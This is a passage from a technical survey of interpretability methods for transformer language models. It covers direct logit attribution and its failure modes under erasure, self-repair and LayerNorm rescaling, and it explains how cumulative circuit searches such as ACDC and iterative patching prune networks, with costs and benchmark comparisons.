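Across 300 random samples of training text, the clearest case was head 0.2. Its ratio stayed near 1 from when it wrote through the end of layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed a median of 91% of its output. The interquartile range was 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes more than cancelled the output.

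Two heads can write opposing vectors without one responding to the other, for example if both respond to the same earlier signal. Janiak and colleagues therefore reran the model, subtracting head 0.2's output only from the value inputs of the erasing heads. This left the erasing heads' attention patterns unchanged, and the rest of the model still received head 0.2's output. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the direct path from head 0.2 to the erasing heads. The ratio still fell later in the patched run, so components after layer 2 also do some erasing.

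To see how this affects DLA, Janiak and colleagues took 30 training samples and scored the heads on the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position. Because the erasing heads also have other functions, they counted only the part of those heads' output that vanished when head 0.2's output was missing. The scores of head 0.2 and of this erasing part had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled 0.61 of every unit that DLA credited to head 0.2, so some of its apparent contribution does seem to get past layer 2. This 61% refers only to the head's effect on the choice between two tokens, while the earlier figure of 91% refers to the whole vector that the head wrote.

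Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which DLA would give misleading results. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with head 0.2's output, and for each they wrote a prompt that made the token the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | First choice | Second choice | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
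| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a method definition in a Python class | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

Head 0.2 had a substantial DLA score on all four prompts. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 different unrelated texts of the same length, and its score barely changed. The same replacement drastically changed the scores of the four highest-scoring heads on each prompt. Head 0.2 favours "bottom" over "top" about as strongly when the text is unrelated, so its score does not come from information about where the object in the cupboard is.

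This last test measured head 0.2's DLA score, not the model's output. It shows that the head's contribution doesn't depend on the prompt, but a constant contribution towards "bottom" could still reach the logits. The evidence that most of it doesn't reach them comes from the erasure measurements, which Janiak and colleagues made on random training text. Their conclusion that the head does not directly contribute to these four predictions needs both results.

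They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside DLA. Averaging cancels a constant push toward one answer. But if a head copied the right name on every prompt and a later head erased its output, the first head would still have a high average score, and only patching would reveal the problem.

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a related pattern in much larger models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the total vectors that different layers add to the stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, adjacent layers added partly opposing vectors in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The similarity averaged about −0.2 and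 went as low as −0.4. For random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, it would typically be within 0.02 of zero. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution to the next layer's input up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. This is evidence that the contribution causes the opposition. The next layer also responded selectively, reversing some of the strongest directions in the layer's output almost exactly and reinforcing others by about half.

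If layers routinely undo part of what the previous layer wrote, DLA scores for components in the first two-thirds of these networks, where the pattern is strongest, probably include contributions that the next layer removes. The size of the error is unknown, because Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors, while a DLA score depends only on the part of the vector that lies along the output direction. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work with DLA, so DLA's record on GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how it performs on newer models. GPT-2 may still contain erasure that a comparison of adjacent layers would miss, since the erasing heads in GELU-4L sat two layers after the head they erased.

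### Self-repair

The name movers in the IOI circuit have the opposite problem. DLA scores them highly, but ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads compensated. Judged by that drop, the name movers would seem hardly to matter. This is a flaw in patching scores, whether researchers patch one component or several, and it doesn't affect DLA.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a toy model to show how close self-repair and erasure can look. One component writes a contribution and a later component responds to it. With a contribution of 2, the two cases come out like this:

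| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| First component's DLA score | 2 | 2 |
| Later component's DLA score, intact model | −2 | 0 |
| Later component's DLA score, first one ablated | 0 | 2 |
| Output before and after the ablation | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| First component's patching score | 0 | 0 |

A component with a high DLA score and a patching score of zero may therefore make no lasting contribution, as in the first column, or supply the entire output, as in the second. Distinguishing these cases requires checking what the later component does in the intact model.

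McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner plays. For every attention and MLP layer, they computed the DLA score for the model's top prediction and measured how far that token's logit fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, the logit fell by less than the DLA score, even though ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and can also break later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except near the end of the network.

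When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top prediction, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top prediction in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated.

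To measure the compensation, McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer in turn and added up the changes in direct effect of all the layers after it. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this total. Nearly all of the response at that depth came from MLP layers that erased less of the logit, while attention layers contributed more when earlier layers were ablated. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, an attention layer with a DLA score of 1 would have a patching score of about 0.3.

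The study also weakened one explanation of backup heads. Wang and colleagues had suggested that they come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model compensated in the same way despite being trained without dropout.

Removing a whole attention layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

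$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the difference, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The head's DLA score is 0.5, while its patching score is 0.2.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for every head of Pythia-1B, an openly released language model, on a million tokens from its training data, and then in other models including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Most heads matter only occasionally, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average, but varied widely between tokens even for the same head. Sometimes it replaced almost none of the head's contribution, and sometimes it replaced more than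 the head had contributed, so the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M with sizeable direct effects, they saw no clear correlation between the direct effect on a token and the loss from ablation.

Part of this self-repair occurs because ablating a head also stops later components from erasing its output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by 0.3. The definition above counts the 0.7 as self-repair, but the patching score of 0.3 fairly measures the head's net contribution. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this behaviour to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did so on different prompts.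 In Pythia-160M, for example, no neuron was among the ten most active for more than 16% of tokens.

The backup name movers are a different case because they add a new contribution. Rushing and Nanda report that on general text these heads sometimes copy names even when the ordinary name movers are intact. When they gave the backup heads the earlier state of the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to copy names. This experiment is crude because it also deletes everything that the layers in between wrote. Still, both groups may respond to the same signal, which the name movers remove once they have copied the name. "Backup" would then describe what these heads do on IOI prompts and not a fixed function.

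Self-repair harms circuit discovery more when it is more complete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so patching will often identify them even if repair halves their scores. Borderline components are at greater risk, because uneven repair can push one below a threshold and leave a less important one above it. Repair can also be nearly complete on the narrow tasks where researchers usually look for circuits, as the 5% drop in IOI shows.

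### What the frozen scale hides

Removing a component changes the scale that DLA freezes, and a short formula gives the resulting error. Let $s$ be the logit, $a$ the component's DLA score, and $\rho$ the old scale divided by the new one. The other components' contributions add up to $s - a$, and the new scale multiplies them by $\rho$. Leaving out the fixed bias, the direct effect of removing the component is

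$$s - \rho\,(s - a) = a - (\rho - 1)(s - a)$$

The DLA score $a$ is off by $(\rho - 1)(s - a)$, an amount that depends on all the other components. If the logit $s$ is 10, the score $a$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 1.02, the effect is 0.31. The scale changes by only 2%, but DLA overstates the effect by more than half because the 2% applies to all of the remaining 9.5. So when a head's score is small, the relative error can be large even if the head barely changes the length of the stream.

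Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They compared each attention head's DLA score for the correct token's logit with the effect on that logit of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the LayerNorm scale. Across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error can be smaller for a logit difference, because any part of the rescaling that moves both logits equally cancels.

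They also removed the cause by replacing the varying scale with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each step so that it could adapt. The resulting version of GPT-2 Small predicted text slightly worse, with a loss of 3.08 against 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned without removing anything. Its DLA error was exactly zero, as the formula requires when $\rho$ is always 1. The ordinary fine-tuned copy had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement.

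Whether the 49% counts as a mistake depends partly on how the direct effect is defined. Baroni and colleagues include the change of scale in it. McGrath and colleagues hold the scale fixed, and under their definition DLA is exact.

The convention matters more for components that work mainly through the scale. GPT-2 Medium has neurons in its last MLP block that write large vectors with almost the same effect on every logit, so their DLA scores on a logit difference are close to zero. But these vectors lengthen the residual stream, which increases the divisor and shrinks the gaps between all the logits, making the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the model's predictions got worse. The same ablations had no effect in the version with a fixed scale.

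Patching has the reverse problem. It lets the scale change, so its scores mix a component's effect with the rescaling of everything else. Rushing and Nanda show that this rescaling alone can look like self-repair. A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream and magnifies what is left. They tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream became shorter on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used an average, and 100% when they used zero.

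For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been pushing it up. Pythia-160M runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no component comes after this head and only the rescaling can explain the rise. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they give 30% as rescaling's share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. They offer the number only as a rough indication. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the scale when ablating, as DLA does.

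### A narrower question, checked by patching

Sometimes a researcher wants to measure only the direct effect. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose worked examples contradict one another, and looks for the heads that resolve the conflict. Earlier heads encode that a conflict exists. Patching one of these with a clean activation removes the conflict and improves the output, so patching identifies the head even though it doesn't resolve the conflict. The paper calls such heads false positives and instead uses logit attribution, which scores each head on what it writes given the evidence it receives. The heads that encode the conflict are still causes of the output, so they are false positives only in a search for the heads that resolve the conflict.

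More often, researchers use DLA to form a hypothesis and an intervention to test it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this with a transformer that fills in Sudoku-like grids. Attention patterns suggested that certain heads each track one region of the grid. DLA then showed such heads lowering the logits of digits already present in their region and raising those of absent ones. Replacing the outputs of two of these heads with averages raised the logits they were expected to suppress by 1.43 and 1.69, while control logits fell by 0.17 and 0.22.

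*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also ranks heads by attribution before intervening on them, and warns that the sum of the scores may not match the intervention's effect. It compares zeroing the selected heads' outputs with substituting their average outputs from prompts that call for the opposite response. Substitution can change the answer even where other components preserve it after zeroing. This makes substitution a useful check on self-repair, since later heads can compensate for a missing output more easily than they can outweigh contrary information.

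In the most extensive recent test, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They examined solutions to mathematical problems in which the model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. On a first batch of cases, they used the logit lens and DLA to identify the MLP layers that write the sign. They kept this choice of layers fixed for a new batch, where they removed the part of those layers' outputs along the direction separating minus from plus. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen layers. The table gives the results for errors in 4×4 determinants. The lead is the logit of the wrong sign minus that of the right one.

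| Model | Errors tested | Change in lead, chosen layers | Change in lead, random layers | Signs corrected (average for random layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 192 | −4.25 | −0.67 | 41 (11.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 147 | −2.52 | −0.42 | 24 (2.1) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 126 | −1.24 | +0.49 | 22 (5.5) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 142 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 11 (4.0) |
| Phi-4-14B | 150 | −0.19 | −2.70 | 2 (3.4) |

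In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the chosen layers clearly mattered more than random ones. In Mistral, the average effect barely differed from the control, though the ablation still corrected more signs. Even in the successful cases, most errors remained, so the layers that DLA helped to identify account for only part of the decision.

Gemma also provides an example of DLA overlooking heads that affect the output. On a second task, integration by parts, several attention heads in layer 60 had DLA scores of zero. When Agarwal and colleagues ablated all the heads that had pushed towards the wrong sign in single-head tests, the wrong sign's lead fell by 1.64 on the first batch and 0.80 on new cases. Ablating control heads changed the lead by no more than 0.02. The heads evidently act through later MLP blocks, and a ranking by DLA would have put them at the bottom.

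DLA fails most clearly on Phi-4, where the layers that write most strongly towards the wrong sign are not the ones whose removal weakens it most. Phi-4's DLA scores are spread almost evenly over about 15 late layers, and the wrong sign led by an average of 19.5 logits on the determinant task. Agarwal and colleagues removed increasingly large sets of layers in order of DLA rank. Removing the top 15 lowered the lead by only 1.34 on determinants and raised it by 2.23 on integration by parts. They conclude that the model writes the sign redundantly. Redundancy would explain why no small set of layers has much effect, but not why removing random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70 when removing the chosen set lowered it by 0.19.

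## How cumulative search prunes a network

A method that scores components separately can discard two interchangeable components when the network needs one of them. Cumulative search avoids this by leaving each removed component out while it tests the next. Once the first of the pair is gone, nothing can replace the second, so removing it noticeably worsens the network's performance.

A cumulative test compares the model as earlier decisions have left it with the same model after one more part is removed. Van Breda and Acar call this family of methods "cumulative" to distinguish it from the single-component patching score, which they call direct logit attribution. Conmy and colleagues introduced the most widely used cumulative method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), in 2023. ACDC removes edges, whereas *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) begins with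 whole heads and MLP blocks.

### ACDC, line by line

Researchers who found circuits by hand mostly followed the same routine. They chose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric to measure it, represented the model as a graph, and used patching to remove the parts the behaviour didn't need. ACDC automates the patching. The user must still supply the graph $G$, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold $\tau$, and work out what the remaining parts do.

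A component's input is the sum of its parents' outputs. To remove an edge, ACDC replaces one parent's term in that sum with that parent's output on the corrupted prompt. The parent's other edges still carry its current output, so a head can lose its connection to one later component and keep its connection to another.

ACDC judges a subgraph by how far its predictions depart from those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the subgraph gives it $Q(t)$, then

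$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Write $D(H)$ for its average over the prompts when only the edges in subgraph $H$ are intact. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set $H$ to the whole graph $G$.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes it reads from.
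3. Take the next node $v$ in this order, and go through its parents one at a time.
4. For a parent $w$, remove the edge from $w$ to $v$ temporarily. Call the result $H'$.
5. Run the model and compute the rise in divergence, $D(H') - D(H)$.
6. If the rise is smaller than $\tau$, make the removal permanent by setting $H$ to $H'$. Otherwise put the edge back.
7. After the last node, return $H$.

The search is cumulative because of step 6. It changes $H$, and the next test uses the new $H$ as its baseline.

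A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. An embedding E feeds two heads, A and B, and both feed the output O, which makes four edges. The only possible answers are "Mary" and "John". The full model gives "Mary" a probability of 95.3%, which stays above 90% when either head is corrupted but falls to 50% when both are. The search uses a threshold of 0.05.

| Edge tested | Probability of "Mary" without it | $D(H')$ | Rise | Decision |
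|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to O | 92.4% | 0.007 | 0.007 | Remove |
| A to O | 50.0% | 0.502 | 0.496 | Keep |
| E to B | 92.4% | 0.007 | 0 | Remove |
| E to A | 50.0% | 0.502 | 0.496 | Keep |

The search returns the path from E through A to O. It keeps A rather than B only because it tested B's edge first. The third test doesn't change the divergence, since by then B has lost its only route to the output. In the intact model, removing the edge from A to O would have raised the divergence by only 0.010, because B would still have been connected to O. A search that tested each edge against the intact model would have discarded all four.

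The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence from the full model, but many rises slightly below $\tau$ can add up to a large one. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings (the descriptions programmers write inside functions). The model's graph has 1,377 edges. With $\tau$ at 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of them, and the resulting circuit had a divergence of 1.2, about 13 times the threshold. With $\tau$ at 0.005, it kept 258, and the divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. Because a circuit's faithfulness can't be inferred from the threshold, users normally run the search at several thresholds and measure each result.

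Conmy and colleagues also tried the tasks' own metrics instead of KL divergence. A search that maximises the logit difference can select subgraphs that favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which makes them poor descriptions of the model. On IOI, some subgraphs had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction, and it does not require the researcher to specify a right and a wrong answer.

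### How well ACDC recovered known circuits

The paper's headline result concerns the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 17. Other researchers had already worked out a circuit for this by hand. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the hand-found circuit and included all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it. This run used the task's own metric, the difference in probability between correct and incorrect years, rather than KL divergence.

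ACDC kept nine heads on IOI at a threshold of 0.0575. All nine were among the 26 that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found, and they were sufficient for the task. The negative name movers appeared only at much lower thresholds.

The result of a single run depends on its threshold, so Conmy and colleagues also compared methods across the whole range of settings. For each setting, they recorded the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that the method found and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the two kinds of edge perfectly and about 0.5 for guessing.

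Cumulative search has been compared with adapted versions of two existing methods. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the components by gradient descent, with a penalty for every component it keeps. The head importance score method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores.

| Task | Measure used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance score |
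|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

With KL divergence, ACDC came first on all three tasks. The other two methods choose components rather than edges, which could put them at a disadvantage here, but ACDC also led when Conmy and colleagues scored the choice of components. With the tasks' own metrics, ACDC came last on Greater-Than and IOI. Its area of 0.461 on Greater-Than is for the same metric as the headline run, so the search found those 68 correct edges at a favourable setting but did poorly over the full range. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as competitive but not robust.

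Conmy and colleagues also warn that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison. The researchers who found them often said their understanding was incomplete, and they probably included edges that do nothing and missed others that matter. Turning their descriptions into lists of edges took further guesswork. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds, which gave 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they left out many connections from early layers that the original researchers had included, because these would have made up more than half the circuit.

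Scoring a method against such a list can count a correct choice as a mistake. On the docstring task, ACDC kept a head that was missing from the circuit as first described. The researchers who first described the circuit later added that head because it improved performance. An area of 0.87 therefore measures agreement with earlier researchers, and some of the remaining disagreement may come from their mistakes.

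Two of the test cases avoid this problem because they are tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is certain. One reverses a list, and the other computes the proportion of a given letter. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced removed activations with zero. When it used corrupted activations, the areas were 0.200 for list reversal and 0.679 for the letter proportion.

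Search methods can also be tested without knowing the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the query, key and value matrices of a trained network along the head dimension, as well as the biases of any MLP blocks. This destroys the network's abilities but leaves simple statistics, such as the average size of its activations, largely unchanged. They then used each method to search this "reset" network for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's predictions. The reset network has no mechanism for producing those predictions, so if a subgraph comes close to them, the search created the mechanism instead of finding it.

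Conmy and colleagues ran this control for induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, on a two-layer model with 305 edges. All three methods matched the original predictions much better in the trained network than in the reset one. The head importance score and subnetwork probing still improved the match somewhat in the reset network, particularly when they replaced activations with zero. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that those two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist. ACDC also did slightly better in the trained network at most circuit sizes, and for circuits of more than 20 edges it produced all the best combinations of few edges and low divergence.

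All these tests measure whether ACDC can find something already known. A separate team made an early attempt to find something new, using ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the resulting subgraph, heads 4.3 and 6.0 bring information about the name to the word "is". MLP block 7 processes it there, and later heads carry it to the end of the sentence. The intermediate step at "is" was unexpected. The team then confirmed, in runs with nothing ablated, that these heads attend to the positions the subgraph implied.

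### Pruning whole components in sweeps

In a paper revised in 2024, Lan and colleagues studied whether GPT-2 Small uses the same parts to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt begins "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3.", continues in the same way to 5, and ends with a fifth name followed by "born in". The corrupted prompts kept the other words but replaced the sequence members with randomly ordered ones. The logit difference compares the next member, here 6, with the last one given, 5.

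Their search, which van Breda and Acar call iterative patching, starts with all 156 heads and MLP blocks. It removes a component by substituting its average activation over the corrupted prompts. The test is whether the remaining circuit $C$ still reaches a fixed share of the full model's logit difference:

$$\frac{LD(C)}{LD(M)} \ge 80\%$$

Cumulative search removes one component at a time and checks whether the remaining network still performs the task well enough. If it does, the component stays out; otherwise, it is put back. The first sweep runs backward from the last layer to the first, testing each layer's MLP block and then its heads. The next runs forward from the first layer to the last, testing the heads before the MLP block. The sweeps alternate until one of them removes nothing.

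A second stage removes edges between the surviving components. Lan and colleagues split each head into its query, key and value inputs, and use path patching to remove one component's effect on another. They keep an edge if removing it would drop performance below 80%, then discard any component left without edges. They describe the procedure as a simpler and coarser variation on ACDC.

ACDC's stopping rule depends on how much the latest removal lowered performance, while iterative patching's depends on how much performance remains. Suppose performance starts at 100%, and removing one component lowers it by 15 percentage points and removing the next lowers it by 6. Iterative patching removes the first, because performance is still at 85%, and keeps the second, because removing it would leave 79%. A rule like ACDC's, with a limit of 10 points per step, would keep the first and remove the second.

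The fixed level guarantees a minimum score, which ACDC's threshold does not, but removing components tested early can use up the allowed drop in score. Some components work against the correct answer, and removing one of them raises the logit difference, so the search can then remove a component that helps. This is partly why the search makes repeated sweeps, since a component that had to stay in the first sweep may be removable in a later one.

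Because the search keeps removing components until it reaches the limit, the circuits scored just above it on their own tasks, with 81.0% for numerals, 81.1% for number words and 80.3% for months. They contain 14, 19 and 13 attention heads, respectively. When Lan and colleagues tried each circuit on the other tasks, the numerals circuit reached 113.5% on months, far more than the months circuit, with only one extra head. The search had looked for a small set of components that passes, so the months circuit's score is weak evidence of how well a circuit of that size could perform. The IOI circuit scored below zero on all three tasks, so the sharing between the three circuits is not simply due to heads that help with every task.

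Four heads (0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1) were very important in all three circuits. Attention patterns suggest that head 4.4 links adjacent members of a sequence, head 7.11 passes information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the most recent member. Head 0.1 seems to respond to any repeated pattern, not just to sequences. The next member of the sequence usually becomes the logit lens's top prediction only after MLP block 9.

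Lan and colleagues also measured how much performance fell when they removed a head from the finished circuit and when they removed it from the intact model. The comparison puts a cumulative test next to a single-component patching score. These are the figures for numerals:

| Head | Fall when removed from the circuit | Fall when removed from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.3% | 4.6% |
| 4.4 | 33.2% | 13.1% |
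| 7.11 | 41.6% | 47.2% |
| 9.1 | 34.9% | 8.8% |
| 1.5 | 27.8% | 14.3% |

Heads 0.1 and 9.1 would look minor if judged only by the intact model. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has backup routes for numerals, which the search had removed from the circuit. They also consider that these heads may themselves be backups, which matter only when other parts are gone. The figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Pruning also doesn't always make a head look more important. For number words, removing head 4.4 reduced performance by 34% in the circuit but by 52% in the full model.

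Lan and colleagues ran only a single backward sweep on Llama-2-7B. They used sequences without other words and limited the numerals to 1 to 9 because the model splits 10 into two tokens. They looked for the most important heads because finding a minimal circuit would have taken more computing power than they had set aside. The resulting sets had 80 to 100 components. Heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 were important on all three tasks, and two of them had attention patterns like those of heads 4.4 and 9.1 in GPT-2 Small.

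They then tested the sets on other prompts by setting the selected heads to zero. The model failed on 96% to 100% of the simple counting sequences it had previously completed correctly, compared with 3% when 100 random heads were removed. On two-digit addition, it failed on 98% to 100% of problems, compared with 33% for random heads. The sets clearly contain heads that the model depends on for sequences and arithmetic. After only one sweep, they probably also contain heads that further sweeps would have removed.

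Lan and colleagues tried to save more time by removing all the heads in a layer together whenever the model still performed well enough without them. They warned that this can miss important heads, because removing a harmful head in the same step can offset the loss of a useful one. Their reported results do not use this shortcut.

### What a search costs

ACDC needs about one run of the model for each edge it tests, with all the prompts processed together. When Conmy and colleagues gave each head of GPT-2 Small separate query, key and value inputs, the graph had 32,923 edges. Iterative patching needs 156 runs for its first sweep and fewer for each later one, because it tests only the components that remain. If about 30 components remain after the first sweep, three more sweeps add roughly 100 runs. The edge stage then tests perhaps 700 connections, which brings the total to around 1,000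 runs, about a thirtieth of ACDC's. In the worst case, where every sweep removes a single component, the sweeps alone would take about 12,000 runs.

The gap widens as models grow. Every component can receive input from every earlier one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The estimates below count Llama-2-7B's edges by the same rules as GPT-2 Small's and assume that the compute for a run is proportional to the number of parameters.

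| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-2-7B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 1,056 | 7 times |
| Edges | 32,923 | about 1.6 million | 48 times |
| Cost of one run | 1 | about 60 | 60 times |
| Cost of one sweep over components | 156 | about 63,000 | 400 times |
| Cost of ACDC | 32,923 | about 96 million | 2,900 times |

Actual running times depend heavily on the settings. For their main IOI run, Conmy and colleagues did not split the attention heads, which by the same count reduces the graph to about 11,600 edges. The run took 8 minutes on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Heavier pruning is probably faster partly because it soon disconnects many components from the output, and the search can then discard their incoming edges without testing them. Choosing a threshold multiplies the total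 time, because each value needs a separate search.

### Faster versions and current software

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shortens each run by storing most of the model's numbers at lower precision. Reducing all of them from 32 bits to 8 ruins the search, because the effect of a single edge is often too small to represent in 8 bits. Even an effect large enough to represent can be lost when the model adds it to the much larger values in the residual stream.

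Because ACDC tests one edge at a time, their method can keep only the head at the start of that edge at 32 bits, and run the other heads at 8 bits and the remaining components at 16. The order of the tests is known in advance, so the program can load the next head's full-precision weights during the current test. The table shows the results for GPT-2 on IOI. The time and memory are for a threshold of 0.001, and the area under the ROC curve is for searches that use KL divergence.

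| Version | Time | Memory | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACDC | 99 min | 6.23 GB | 0.98 |
| Everything at 8 bits | 28 min | 4.15 GB | 0.53 |
| Mixed precision | 21 min | 4.24 GB | 0.96 |

The loss in accuracy was larger on the docstring task, where the area fell from 0.95 to 0.89. On IOI, ordinary ACDC scored 0.98 with KL divergence and 0.97 with the task metric, well above the 0.869 and 0.589 that Conmy and colleagues reported. On the docstring task, its scores were slightly lower than theirs. The comparison between versions is informative, but the absolute values depend on set-up details that differ between the two papers.

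A fivefold speedup does not change how search time grows with model size. If ordinary ACDC takes 99 minutes on GPT-2, the 2,900-fold increase estimated above means that searching Llama-2-7B would take about 200 days on the same hardware, or about 40 with mixed precision. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that their method makes searching moderately larger models more feasible but does not solve the problem for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Edge attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once.

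Current software still includes ACDC. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library with 13 discovery algorithms. ACDC is one of six they class as stable, meaning they have tested it on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All the algorithms store their results in the same format, so a user can run ACDC and a gradient method on the same task and compare the circuits. By their count, the other libraries they surveyed each offer at most two stable discovery algorithms.

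In CircuitKIT, ACDC works only with whole heads and MLP blocks, not single neurons. Seth and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's design, but Conmy and colleagues had run ACDC on the neurons of their compiled transformers, so the limit comes from CircuitKIT's implementation. Searching over neurons would still be impractical in a large language model because there are so many edges between them. Seth and colleagues note that ACDC needs much more computation than the gradient methods, and they recommend one of those methods as the default.

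## Where cumulative search misses or misplaces causes

A cumulative search can return a circuit that reproduces the model's output but leaves out components the model uses. The order of the tests alone can determine which ones it leaves out. A network with four components is enough to show this:

$$\text{output} = \max(A, B) + C \times D$$

Each component has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the output is 2 when all components are clean and 0 when all are corrupted. Either A or B alone is enough to make the first term 1, while the second term is 1 only when both C and D are 1.

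Suppose a search starts from the clean run, corrupts one component at a time, and makes the change permanent if the output falls by less than 0.5.

| Component tested | Output before | Output after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | Remove |
| B | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| C | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| D | 2 | 1 | Keep |

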